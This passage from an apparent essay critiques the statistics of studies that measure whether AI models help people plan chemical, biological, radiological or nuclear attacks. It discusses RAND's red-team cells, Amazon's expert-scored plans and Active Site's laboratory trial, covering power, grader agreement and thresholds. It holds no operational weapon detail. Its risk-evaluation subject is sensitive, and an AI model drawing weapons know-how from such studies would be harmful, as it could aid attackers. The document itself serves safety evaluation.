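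For AI risk, this suggests trusting the direction of a result more than its size. That makes any safety rule that depends on whether uplift exceeds a numerical threshold harder to apply, because two competent analysts could disagree about whether the uplift in the same trial exceeds it.

### Which lessons carry over to AI risk

Small samples contributed to psychology's excess of positive findings, but in studies of AI risk, which often report null results, they can produce false reassurance. In the trial with 20 people per group, the real 10-point gain would go undetected 89 percent of the time. In about 29 percent of such trials, the AI group would do no better than the control group.

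Suppose a safety team thinks a new model is equally likely to give this gain or none. The team runs the small trial and finds no significant effect. That result had a probability of 89 percent if the gain was real and 95 percent if it was not, so the probability of a real gain falls only from 50 percent to 48. With 290 people per group, the same result would lower it to 17 percent.

Small trials are much better at detecting very large effects. If the AI raised success from 20 to 70 percent, 20 people per group would give about 96 percent power. A null result from such a trial is therefore decent evidence that the AI does not turn novices into competent practitioners, but poor evidence against a moderate gain. A significance test cannot determine whether a moderate gain matters, because that depends on how many people might try and how bad one success would be.

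Flexible analysis can also favour a null result. A developer that hopes to find no uplift can adopt a strict definition of success, include participants who barely used the model, or correct for multiple comparisons across a long list of outcomes. Each choice has a respectable justification, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether the developer made it out of caution or because it helped produce a null result.

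Psychologists could check their field because they could rerun most of its experiments. In an AI study, the model is part of the experimental material, and its developer may have changed or withdrawn it before anyone else can repeat the trial. Tyner and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in a hypothetical repeat of a 2009 study that used President Obama as an example. The new team could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, depending on which feature of the original mattered. The problem is worse for a team repeating an uplift study on a newer model. If the team finds a larger effect, the first study may have missed something, the model may have improved, or people may have become better at using AI. The second result helps judge the newer model, but it can't show whether the first result was right.

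There are also too few published uplift studies to calculate a meaningful replication rate. The Open Science Collaboration had 488 articles from three journals to draw from, while only nine of the uplift studies in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had been published. A rate based on published studies would also leave out developers' unpublished results.

One 2015 finding about replication in psychology seems to apply to AI studies too. Replication succeeded more often when the original p-value was low and the original effect was large, while the original team's experience and expertise made almost no difference. These are loose correlations within psychology, and the expertise measured was that of the researchers who ran the studies, not that of graders. They are still a reason to look at an AI study's sample and confidence interval before considering how distinguished its contributors are.

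### What each remedy fixes

Preregistration is the easiest remedy. Before collecting data, a team records its hypothesis, main outcome and planned analysis in a time-stamped public document. This stops the team from choosing the analysis that gives the most welcome answer, and lets readers see any later change. Preregistration does not increase statistical power or make the chosen analysis the only reasonable one. Another team might have registered a different plan and reached a different conclusion from the same data. *Principles and Guidelines*, the 2026 workshop paper on randomized trials in AI evaluation, adds that preregistration gives weak protection against selective reporting if the team need not disclose its outcomes. For example, a developer could preregister ten trials and publish the results of only three.

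Registered reports go further, because a journal reviews the plan before the study begins and commits to publishing the result whatever it is, provided the team follows the plan. This removes the incentive to report a positive finding and, in studies of AI risk, would also remove the incentive to report a null. Reviewers can also reject a sample of 20 before anyone wastes effort on it. However, the model may be out of date by the time the review ends. For biological work, reviewers would also need to see tasks that a journal should not print.

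Pooling several trials increases the number of participants. Fifteen trials with 20 people in each group would together have about 80 percent power to detect the 10-point gain, provided they all measured the same thing. Uplift studies differ in their models, tasks and control groups, so their average result may not apply to any real situation. Pooling also preserves any bias in the individual studies. When the Open Science Collaboration combined each original result with its replication, 68 percent of the effects were significant, compared with 36 percent in the replications alone. In the 2026 project, combining results gave the highest success rate of the thirteen methods. The combined results included the original studies, which had been selected for positive findings. The selection of AI trials could instead favour null results.

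Bayesian analysis starts from a stated range of belief about the effect, called a prior, and updates it with the data. Suppose a team thinks the most likely gain is 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10, which means it sees about a two in three chance of a gain between 0 and 20. If the small trial shows a gap of 30 points, the team's best estimate rises only to about 17, which guards against exaggeration. If the trial shows no gap, the estimate falls to about 6, with about a one in three chance that the true gain is above 10. Reporting that chance is more honest than reporting "no significant effect". The method's weakness is its reliance on the prior, which here has nearly twice as much influence as the data, so a developer and a critic who begin far apart would mostly stay far apart. They can at least show readers how the conclusion changes under each starting point.

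If several teams used the same tasks, scoring rules and control conditions, they could more easily compare models over time and combine their results sensibly. Each new model would still need new participants, because people who have already done a task are no longer fair subjects for it. The main risk is that every study would share the same error if the common task turned out to be a poor stand-in for the real danger. Widely used tasks are also more likely to leak, and models may then be trained on them.

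*Principles and Guidelines* combines several of these remedies and adds a hierarchy of openness. At the lowest level, researchers disclose which practices they followed. They then share the data, code and materials, and an independent party verifies that these are complete and that the code produces the reported results. At the highest level, other researchers rerun the analysis, try alternative analyses and test the question on new participants. The paper recommends that researchers make stronger causal claims only as a study moves up this hierarchy. Researchers can't share everything from biological studies, but an auditor with security clearance could verify a trial whose tasks stay secret. Repeating the trial with new participants would still require the developer to provide access to the same model.

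The paper also recommends stating results in a fixed form that gives the population, the task, the AI access, the estimated effect with its interval, the comparison group and the period. A developer that reported the interval could not easily present an uninformative null result as a finding of safety. Describing evidence by degrees, as suggestive or strong, which the paper also advises, helps prevent the same mistake.

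Its threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims is harder to apply to claims of danger. It protects a young field from announcing benefits that aren't there, and in the worked example it would cut false alarms by nine-tenths. But it would also reduce the power of the 20-person groups from 11 percent to about 2 percent, and a team would need about 490 people per group to reach 80 percent power. A safety team that used the threshold to decide when to worry would miss more real uplift than before. The rule makes most sense for claims that AI helps people, with a separate test for claims that it does not, using a margin chosen in advance.

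The paper acknowledges that some teams will find its guidelines hard to meet, and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. It doesn't offer a lighter version, on the grounds that strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. A small trial with a perfect public record would still have 11 percent power, though outsiders could see from the record that its power was low.

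## Attack plans scored by experts at RAND and Amazon

Researchers can't carry out an attack plan to see whether it works, and they have no answer key, because many different plans could succeed. Instead, they ask specialists to read each plan and judge how likely it is to work, and they use that judgement in place of an outcome. A larger sample can't solve this problem. Gupta and colleagues, whose Amazon study is among the largest of this kind, concede that such judgements are "necessarily projective rather than empirically grounded". The result then depends on how the graders formed their opinions, how much they disagreed, and how the researchers combined their scores.

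### RAND's fifteen teams

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested language models from summer 2023. The models are long out of date, but the scoring is still useful. Forty-five researchers from RAND and Gryphon Scientific, the firm that wrote OpenAI's tasks, formed 15 teams of three, called cells. Each cell played a malicious group and had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for a biological attack. OpenAI's participants had a single session of at most five hours.

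The main comparison involved 12 "red cells" and four scenarios. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. Three extra cells, all with AI, tested the effect of background knowledge. Two "crimson" cells had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and a "black" cell knew language models very well but lacked either biological or operational experience.

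Eight graders scored the plans from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four biology specialists judged biological feasibility, and four security specialists judged operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two averages into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. An attack fails if either the biology or the operation fails, so this score penalizes lopsided plans. A plan that scores 3 on both counts has a viability of 3.0, while one that scores 5 and 1 has 2.2.

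The graders set their scores using a Delphi procedure, a structured method of pooling expert opinion that RAND developed. Each grader first scored the plans alone. At a two-day meeting, the grader who had scored a plan lowest explained why, then the grader who had scored it highest did the same, and then the others added any new points. Everyone then submitted a final score. In a classic Delphi exercise, the experts remain anonymous so that rank and confidence carry less weight, but these graders discussed their scores face to face.

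The average final scores for the 12 red cells were as follows.

| | Internet only (4 cells) | With AI (8 cells) | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.38 | −0.75 | 0.37 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.38 | +0.31 | 0.41 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The cells with AI did slightly worse overall, but chance could easily have produced the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the study could not exclude a gain that would have raised the average plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3. Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could detect a difference of about 1 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. That seems optimistic, because even with ten times as many cells, a gap would have to reach almost 0.3 to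 be significant. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.22 would require more than thirty times as many cells.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of these models. The comparison alone can't support that, but no plan scored well enough to count as satisfactory, and the chat logs contained no critical help that wasn't available on the internet. The researchers also acknowledge that the participants may have lacked the skill to imitate real attackers, or that the study's design may have prevented anyone from writing a good plan. Either problem could produce a null result even with a dangerous model. The finding also applies only to models with safeguards on, and cells using LLM A complained that it refused many questions.

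### What the consensus scores hide

Discussion lets a grader who misread a plan find out before the scores are final. But once graders have heard one another's reasons, their agreement no longer shows that they would have reached the same view separately. Mouton and colleagues publish final averages, with no measure of how widely the graders' initial scores varied. They write that the graders mostly agreed from the start and made only modest changes. Yet formal adjudication coincided with an average drop in score of more than 0.50 points, over twice the 0.22-point difference between cells with and without AI.

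If discussion lowered every plan's score by the same amount, the drop would cancel out when researchers compare the groups. Discussion would distort the comparison only if it led graders to mark some plans down more than others, which readers can't check from the final scores.

The drop clearly matters for the black cell, which finished late and never had its plan formally discussed. Only four graders scored the plan. Its viability score of 5.24 was the highest of all 15, and Walsh noted that this was almost double the average of the corresponding red cells. He and RAND both took this as a sign that a team's make-up matters more than its access to AI. They are probably right, since the two crimson cells came last and third from last. But if discussion had lowered the scores for both halves of the black cell's plan by half a point each, its viability would have been about 4.7, and a red cell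 with 5.11 would have come first.

Research on grant applications, which experts also score without an answer key, gives another reason for caution. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of European research funding, cites studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement among reviewers without making the final score more reliable. This can happen if a panel adopts the view of its most persuasive member, because another panel's most persuasive member might hold a different view. In the Marie Curie data, reviewers agreed closely even before they met, so there was little disagreement for discussion to mask.

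The viability score also doesn't show which half of a plan is weak. One red cell with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations, among the best in the study, and 1.25 for biology, the worst of all 15. Its members had based their operational plan on mistaken biological assumptions. A security specialist and a biologist could read that plan carefully and reach opposite conclusions, but RAND's formula combined the two scores into a viability score of 2.37.

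### Amazon's study of four kinds of weapon

Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to take part in their study, published in July 2026. Over 2,000 registered, and 527 produced usable plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Participants generally had some relevant college coursework but no degree in the field, though the nuclear part had no minimum requirement.

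Within each domain, the researchers formed three groups. One planned for six hours with ordinary internet search, and another for six hours with the AI. The third planned without the AI on one day and returned on another for four hours to revise its plans with the AI's help. This let the researchers distinguish generative uplift (the AI's help in writing a plan from scratch) from revisionist uplift (its help in improving an existing plan).

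The revisionist comparison is flawed because nobody revised a plan without the AI, so any improvement could come from the AI or from four more hours of work. The study partly addresses this by requiring a gain to appear in both comparisons.

Sixty-seven specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved the AI. To keep this hidden, staff removed any sentence in which a participant mentioned the AI. Two technical experts and two operational experts, who had backgrounds in terrorism research, the military, intelligence or policing, scored each plan separately. An extra grader joined when scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on a probability estimate. The researchers then averaged the scores.

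Graders judged each stage of a plan as though every earlier stage had succeeded. Unlike OpenAI's scoring, this method can detect help with a late stage even when a participant got an early one wrong. To judge the whole plan, graders also estimated the probability that the attacker would deliver the weapon and the probability that the attack would cause mass casualties.

| Domain | Material uplift | AI-assisted work rated expert level | Chance-of-success thresholds crossed |
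|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | Mass casualties only |
| Biological | No | 19% | Neither |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | Both |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | Not crossed (delivery only) |

The chemical result shows why a model's expertise and its uplift need separate tests. Graders rated the AI's help as expert level in 69 percent of cases, slightly more often than in the radiological domain, but the help did not raise the technical quality of people's plans. Perhaps participants couldn't use the advice, or could find equivalent advice online. The AI improved the operational side of existing chemical plans, but not enough to meet the rule.

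Six months earlier, Amazon had summarized what appears to be the same study in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), which mentions nearly 800 participants and "a meaningful performance uplift in the radiological domain". The later figure of 527 may count only people whose plans were usable, although the group sizes in the later paper add up to 531. If about a third of participants dropped out or wrote unusable plans, the comparison is fair only if their reasons were similar with and without the AI. In the radiological domain, the group that planned with the AI from the start had 35 people left, compared with 42 and 43 in the other groups.

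Krishna and colleagues also report that the model stayed below Amazon's overall threshold, which the company's safety framework sets at material uplift beyond what public research and existing tools provide. The radiological results met all the criteria in the later paper, and neither report explains how Amazon weighed that domain against the other three. Amazon responded to the finding with additional training and stronger content filters. Gupta and colleagues write that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again, but they give no figures for the second test.

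### Two panels, two probabilities

The biological plans show how much a result can depend on the way researchers combine expert opinions. Technical graders put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6 percent, while operational graders put it at 19.6 percent. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, so the plans stayed below the 4 percent threshold. The operational figure would have exceeded the threshold, and so would the average of the two, 11.1 percent.

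The panels differed in other domains too, though never by as large a factor.

| Domain | Delivery: technical | Delivery: operational | Threshold | Mass casualties: technical | Mass casualties: operational | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 23% | 55% | 11% | 19% | 3% |
| Biological | 7% | 25% | 26% | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% |
| Radiological | 23% | 25% | 7% | 21% | 21% | 2% |
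| Nuclear | 8% | 14% | 17% | Not scored | Not scored | None |

Using the lower figure makes sense if each panel judged only its own half of the plan. The science and the operation both have to work, so the chance that both do can't be greater than the chance of the less likely one. It could be much smaller. If the two halves were independent, the chance would be

0.026 × 0.196 ≈ 0.005

or half a percent. However, the written guidelines asked both panels about the plan in its entirety. If they were estimating the same probability, the lower figure is just the more reassuring of two opinions, and a safety team needs a reason to prefer it.

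For biological plans, the technical panel's estimate is probably closer to the truth, because a biologist can see that a production method would fail, while a former police officer may have to trust that it would work. But that is a reason to prefer the panel with more technical knowledge, whereas Amazon's rule is to prefer whichever panel is more sceptical. If the biologists had been alarmed and the security specialists had not, the same rule would have set the biologists' warning aside.

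The choice didn't change Amazon's overall conclusion that there was no material uplift in biology. Even the operational estimate for delivery, 25 percent, was one point below its threshold. But a reader who saw only "below threshold" would have missed a sevenfold disagreement.

The rule for calling in an extra grader could also miss disagreements of this size. Two graders who put the chance of mass casualties at 0 and 29 percent would not trigger it, although their average of 14.5 percent would be more than three times the biological threshold. A tolerance of 30 percentage points is far too wide when the decision depends on whether a figure is above or below 4 percent, though it may suit estimates spread evenly between 0 and 100.

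### Thresholds from past plots

Amazon took most of these thresholds from a database of past plots to use chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The database contains 89 biological plots in which the plotters apparently intended to release an agent. They released one in 23 cases, or about 26 percent, which became the threshold for delivery. None of the plots caused 100 or more casualties, the scale the study's participants had to aim for. Four caused at least 10, so Gupta and colleagues adopted 4 percent as a reasonable upper bound for mass casualties.

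The 4 percent threshold therefore describes attacks with a tenth of the casualties that graders were asked to consider. The record for attacks with at least 100 casualties would give a threshold of zero, which any plan with some chance of success would cross. The sample is also small. Even if past plots were a perfect guide, 4 cases out of 89 would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 11 percent, a range that includes the technical panel's 2.6 percent. More data will be hard to find, since Mouton and colleagues count only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years.

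The comparison also assumes that a grader's 4 percent means the same as 4 in 100 real plots. The study's own figures make that doubtful. In the historical record, plotters released an agent in 214 of 387 chemical plots, and 11 of those releases, about 5 percent, caused 100 or more casualties. The technical graders gave chemical plans an 11 percent chance of delivery and the same chance of mass casualties, as if nearly every delivered weapon would cause them. They rated delivery as much less likely than it has been in real plots, and mass casualties after delivery as much more likely. Part of the gap may exist because the study's participants had to aim for mass casualties while many real plotters aimed lower, which would be another reason not to use past plots as the benchmark.

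The thresholds do not measure uplift either, because they compare plans written with AI to the historical record and leave out the plans that other participants wrote without it. If both sets of plans had the same chance of success, crossing a threshold would show only that the scenario was easier than past attacks or that the graders were more generous. The thresholds also vary oddly between domains. A 10 percent chance of delivery would count as alarming for a radiological weapon, because plotters have rarely managed to use one, but would be far below the 55 percent threshold for a chemical weapon.

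Researchers could reasonably use the record of real plots to check the graders. The graders would estimate each plot's chance of success from a description that omits the outcome, and researchers would see whether plots rated at 5 percent succeeded about 5 percent of the time. The check would be rough because so few plots succeeded, but it would show whether a panel's estimates were several times too high.

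### Measuring how closely graders agree

Gupta and colleagues don't report a coefficient of agreement between graders or the share of plans that needed an extra grader. Readers can see that the technical and operational panels' scores differed on average, but not how much two technical experts differed on the same plan.

For yes-or-no judgements, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which asks how much better than chance two graders agree:

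κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much graders agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two graders each call 90 percent of plans unworkable. If they did so at random, they would agree on 82 percent of plans. If they actually agree on 88 percent, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.33.

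For numerical scores, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between plans. An ICC of 0.4 means that 40 percent of the variation comes from the plans and 60 percent from the graders. If all the plans are about equally bad, small differences of opinion make up most of the variation, and the ICC is low even when the graders are careful. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes this effect in research funding. Seven earlier studies had found ICCs between 0.00 and 0.50, but several covered a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18 percent. A reanalysis with the full range gave higher values of about 0.6. Novices' attack plans may similarly cluster at the bottom of the scale, which would lower the ICC.

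Grant reviewers are the closest large comparison group. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.19 in the sciences, 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences, and 0.23 in medical research, though one study that modelled the review process more fully found 0.80. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) point out in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* that most studies report one average for all proposals, even though reliability can vary by discipline. Amazon's four domains would need separate reliability coefficients for the same reason.

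Nobody outside the study knows the figure for attack plans, but a reliability of 0.4 for one grader would be plausible. Averaging several graders helps, because their random errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k graders when one grader has reliability r:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.4, the average score from two graders has a reliability of 0.8 / 1.4 ≈ 0.57, and the average from four has a reliability of 1.6 / 2.2 ≈ 0.73. Unreliable scores require more participants, because graders' errors widen the spread of scores and make a real difference harder to detect. To keep the same statistical power, a team needs the sample size for perfect scores divided by the reliability. With one grader, the team needs 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as many people.

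| Graders per plan | Reliability of the average | Sample needed, compared with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.75 times |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.4 times |
| 8 | 0.84 | 1.2 times |

In the biological part of Amazon's study, 49 people planned with the AI from the start and 90 planned without it. If the AI truly improved the technical quality of plans by half a standard deviation, a two-sided test at the usual 0.05 threshold would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain, assuming perfectly reliable scores. With two technical graders and a combined reliability of 0.57, the chance would be a little over half, and the study's correction for multiple comparisons would reduce it further. Amazon's null result for biology may be correct, but readers can't tell how much reassurance it offers without knowing how reliable the scores were.

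The figure of 0.73 would not apply to Amazon's plans, even though each had four graders. The formula assumes that graders differ only by random error, but Amazon's graders came from two panels with different knowledge. Each technical score came from two graders, or three if the first two disagreed enough.

### Careless errors and real disagreements

Graders who skim a plan or misunderstand a scale add noise, and better preparation can reduce it. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, had 75 professors of public health score short descriptions of proposals. Those who first watched a brief training video scored more accurately, agreed more closely with one another and spent more time on the criteria. The video helped experienced reviewers as well as new ones.

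Some disagreement remains even when people read carefully. *Registered report protocol*, the plan for a large study of grant reviewers in Norway, treats some disagreement as desirable because no reviewer has a complete overview of a field. The finished study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), used 134,991 reviews from four funders to look for links between agreement and reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, as well as the research area and the depth of the review. Several links were statistically significant, but most were small. Funders and AI developers should therefore not expect to remove most disagreement just by choosing different experts.

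Conferences have tested this more directly by reviewing the same work twice. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees in 2014. They divided the reviewers at random, and authors had to answer each committee separately. NeurIPS ran a similar experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23.0 percent of the papers.

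Because most submissions are rejected, two committees that each accepted 22.7 percent of papers at random would disagree on only 35 percent. The observed disagreement therefore gives a kappa of about 0.35. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Many of these were close calls, and counting near-misses as agreement lowers the disagreement to 16.0 percent.

The experiment matters for studies like RAND's because one panel's consensus can hide how differently another panel would have decided, even though committees are supposed to smooth out individual opinions. RAND could have sent its plans to two panels of four, each with two biologists and two security specialists, and compared their final scores. Graders of attack plans might agree more closely than conference reviewers, because a production method either works or doesn't, while reviewers judge originality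 and importance, which are partly matters of taste. But the graders also have less experience of successful examples.

A study can separate careless errors from real disagreements by having some graders score a few plans again weeks later. If their new scores contradict the old ones, the problem is noise. If the scores hold, and the technical experts agree with one another but not with the operational experts, the two kinds of expertise lead to different conclusions. Amazon already has the scores needed to compare disagreement within each panel with disagreement between the panels.

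### Combining and reporting the scores

Averaging works well for random error, particularly when a study compares plans written with and without AI. If each grader sees a similar mix of the two, a grader who is too generous to every plan raises both groups' scores equally, and the difference between them stays the same. This bias doesn't cancel when an average is compared with a fixed threshold. If every biological grader doubled the true probability, the estimated uplift in percentage points would also double, and a safe plan could cross the 4 percent threshold. Adding graders would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

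Calling in an adjudicator only for the plans that need one takes less work than adding a grader to every plan. But Amazon's procedure averaged the extra score with the others, which reduced the effect of a disagreement on the final score without resolving it. Asking the original graders for their reasons would be more informative. If one of them missed a paragraph, the team can correct the score, and if they disagree about whether a method works, it can record both views. The RAND meeting made this possible, and keeping the scores from before and after the discussion would show what it changed.

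Reporting the spread is the easiest improvement, and it discloses nothing about how to build a weapon. For each domain, a developer could publish each panel's estimates, an agreement coefficient, the adjudication rate, and the distribution of plans from worst to best. The distribution matters because a few dangerous plans can go unnoticed in an average. Amazon's technical graders gave 94 AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties. The average could be the same whether every plan had a slim chance or two were almost certain to work, a third had a modest chance and 91 were hopeless, but a safety team would respond very differently to the two cases.

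Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could score plans first and human experts could then check the scores, which would make large studies cheaper. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) offer some early support for this in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They built an automated grader for written laboratory procedures and found in preliminary work that it matched human experts using the same scoring rubrics. However, they call for a more rigorous study before anyone relies on it, and instructions for common laboratory techniques are easier to mark than a whole plan.

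An expert who sees the AI's score first may drift towards it, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that either score is accurate. It would be safer for experts to score a random sample without seeing the AI's results. Even a perfect match on that sample would show only that the AI reproduces expert opinion, including any mistakes the experts share.

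## The Active Site laboratory trial with 153 novices

A laboratory trial doesn't need experts to judge what would work, because instruments can show whether cells are alive or whether a piece of DNA has the right sequence. Active Site, a US non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. If any uplift study deserves to be called a gold standard, this one probably does, because the team registered its main outcome before participants began, assigned them to groups at random, did not tell assessors who was in which group, and published its analysis code.

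### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The team recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science, so they were new to laboratory work but often not to biology. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to an AI group and 76 to an internet group, using a public source of random numbers the team could not influence. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. RAND's participants, who only had to complete a written task, had at most 80 hours.

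Before random assignment, all participants had four hours of general training in using language models. The AI group could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read online forums but not post in them. The team blocked AI tools for this group, and email and messaging for everyone. Four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

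The trial had five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid, and the last was measuring an amount of RNA. The three core tasks in between were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, since someone who fails at any of them can't build a virus from its genetic sequence.

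Two coordinators who knew the group assignments collected the samples and shuffled them before the assessors saw them. Instruments then counted living cells, read DNA sequences and measured quantities. Using instruments avoided the grader disagreements that complicated the RAND and Amazon studies, although people still had to set the pass marks. Participants knew which group they were in, as they do in almost any trial of a chatbot.

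The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues write that funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

### A null result with signs of help

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group. The one-sided p-value was 0.759, so chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the AI group about three times in four.

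| Task | Internet | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and slightly worse on the main outcome. These results are compatible because the main outcome depends on so few people. Suppose AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.42, and the internet group's true rate was 6.6 percent. The AI group would then average about seven successes, but it would have four or fewer about one time in seven.

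The figure of 1.42 is the estimate for a typical task of this sort from a Bayesian model that Hong and colleagues fitted to all five tasks together. Its 95 percent credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, the range that contains the true ratio with 95 percent probability if the model is right. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86 percent. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio was 1.32 even though the AI group had fewer successes there, because the model treats the tasks as related and good results in cell culture raise the estimates for the other tasks. That is reasonable if AI helps about equally with every task, but much less so if it helps with one task and misleads people on another. The team also chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the registered one.

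The best evidence that AI helped with a single task comes from cell culture. The AI group led by 13.5 points (p = 0.059), and by 17 points (p = 0.025) among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI access "did improve" cell culture performance. That claim is too strong, because the result for everyone who entered the trial narrowly missed the usual significance threshold, even with a one-sided test and no correction for testing four tasks. The analysis of regular attenders excludes people who may have left because of the AI, for example out of frustration with it.

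The improvement in virus production is also less clear than the success rates of 18 percent with AI and 12 percent without it suggest, because much of the gap comes from the earlier cell culture task. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, and 53 qualified in the AI group, compared with 42 in the internet group. Of those who qualified, about 26 percent succeeded with AI and 21 percent without.

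The team also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead at 21. (Active Site gives the count as 16 of 17 in its summary for general readers.) Like OpenAI's five tasks, these steps are not independent evidence. In this trial, nobody could reach a later step without passing the earlier ones, so an early lead would tend to persist. But this measure uses data from everyone, including the large majority who never finished. In a separate model of how far people progressed, the probability that AI helped was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

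Overall, the results are consistent with the AI model making it easier to start and to get further, without any visible increase in the number of people who finished. They are also consistent with the model having no effect on finishing, and the trial doesn't show which is correct.

### Why the trial had so little power

Power was low because the tasks were much harder than the team expected. The team had assumed from pilot work that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference.

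The team assumed a 53 percent success rate for cell culture without AI, close to the actual 55 percent. Its assumptions were furthest off for DNA assembly, where it expected success rates of 58.5 percent without AI and 85.5 percent with it, but the actual rates were 18 and 16 percent. It had expected AI to help most with this task, but this was the only one on which the AI group did worse. For virus production, it had assumed 42 percent without AI and 63 percent with it.

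Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6 percent (5 of 76 people). The trial had roughly 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (successes per failure), which would have raised the rate to about 12 percent. It had roughly 73 percent power to detect a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17 percent. If AI had nearly doubled the number of people who could complete the core tasks, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times in three.

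This is a floor effect, the loss of information when a task is so hard that almost nobody in any group succeeds. If nobody can do the task, a trial of any size gives no information about how much AI helps with parts of it. A less extreme floor loses less information. If half of the internet group had succeeded, doubling the odds would have raised the rate to 67 percent, a gap of 17 points instead of 6. Random variation is also greater near 50 percent, but not enough to cancel the benefit of the larger gap, and the same number of people would have given nearly 70 percent power.

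Only nine people completed the sequence, so a little luck could have reversed the result. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. If success at DNA assembly were unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have managed both. Four people in the AI group and five in the other did, so a few participants were probably unusually capable, and chance decided which group they joined.

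So few novices in either group succeeded that the ratio between the groups is hard to measure, but the trial measured the success rates fairly well. The 95 percent interval for the AI group's rate runs from about 2 to 13 percent. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 points in favour of the internet to 7 points in favour of AI. The trial therefore shows that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent at this work within eight weeks. By the margin test from the discussion of OpenAI's study, it could show that the gain was below 10 percentage points, but not quite that it was below 5. A gain of 5 points from a base of 6.6 percent would increase the number of capable people by about three-quarters.

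The obvious remedy is to recruit more people. An 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would require a little over 300 in each group, four times as many as in this trial, which cost $1.9 million. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate the base rate better and longer trials to give more people time to finish. Easier tasks would also raise the success rate, but they would be less like the work that matters. Scoring people on intermediate steps costs the least, but someone who completes only some of the steps has not produced a virus.

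### Changes made after the trial began

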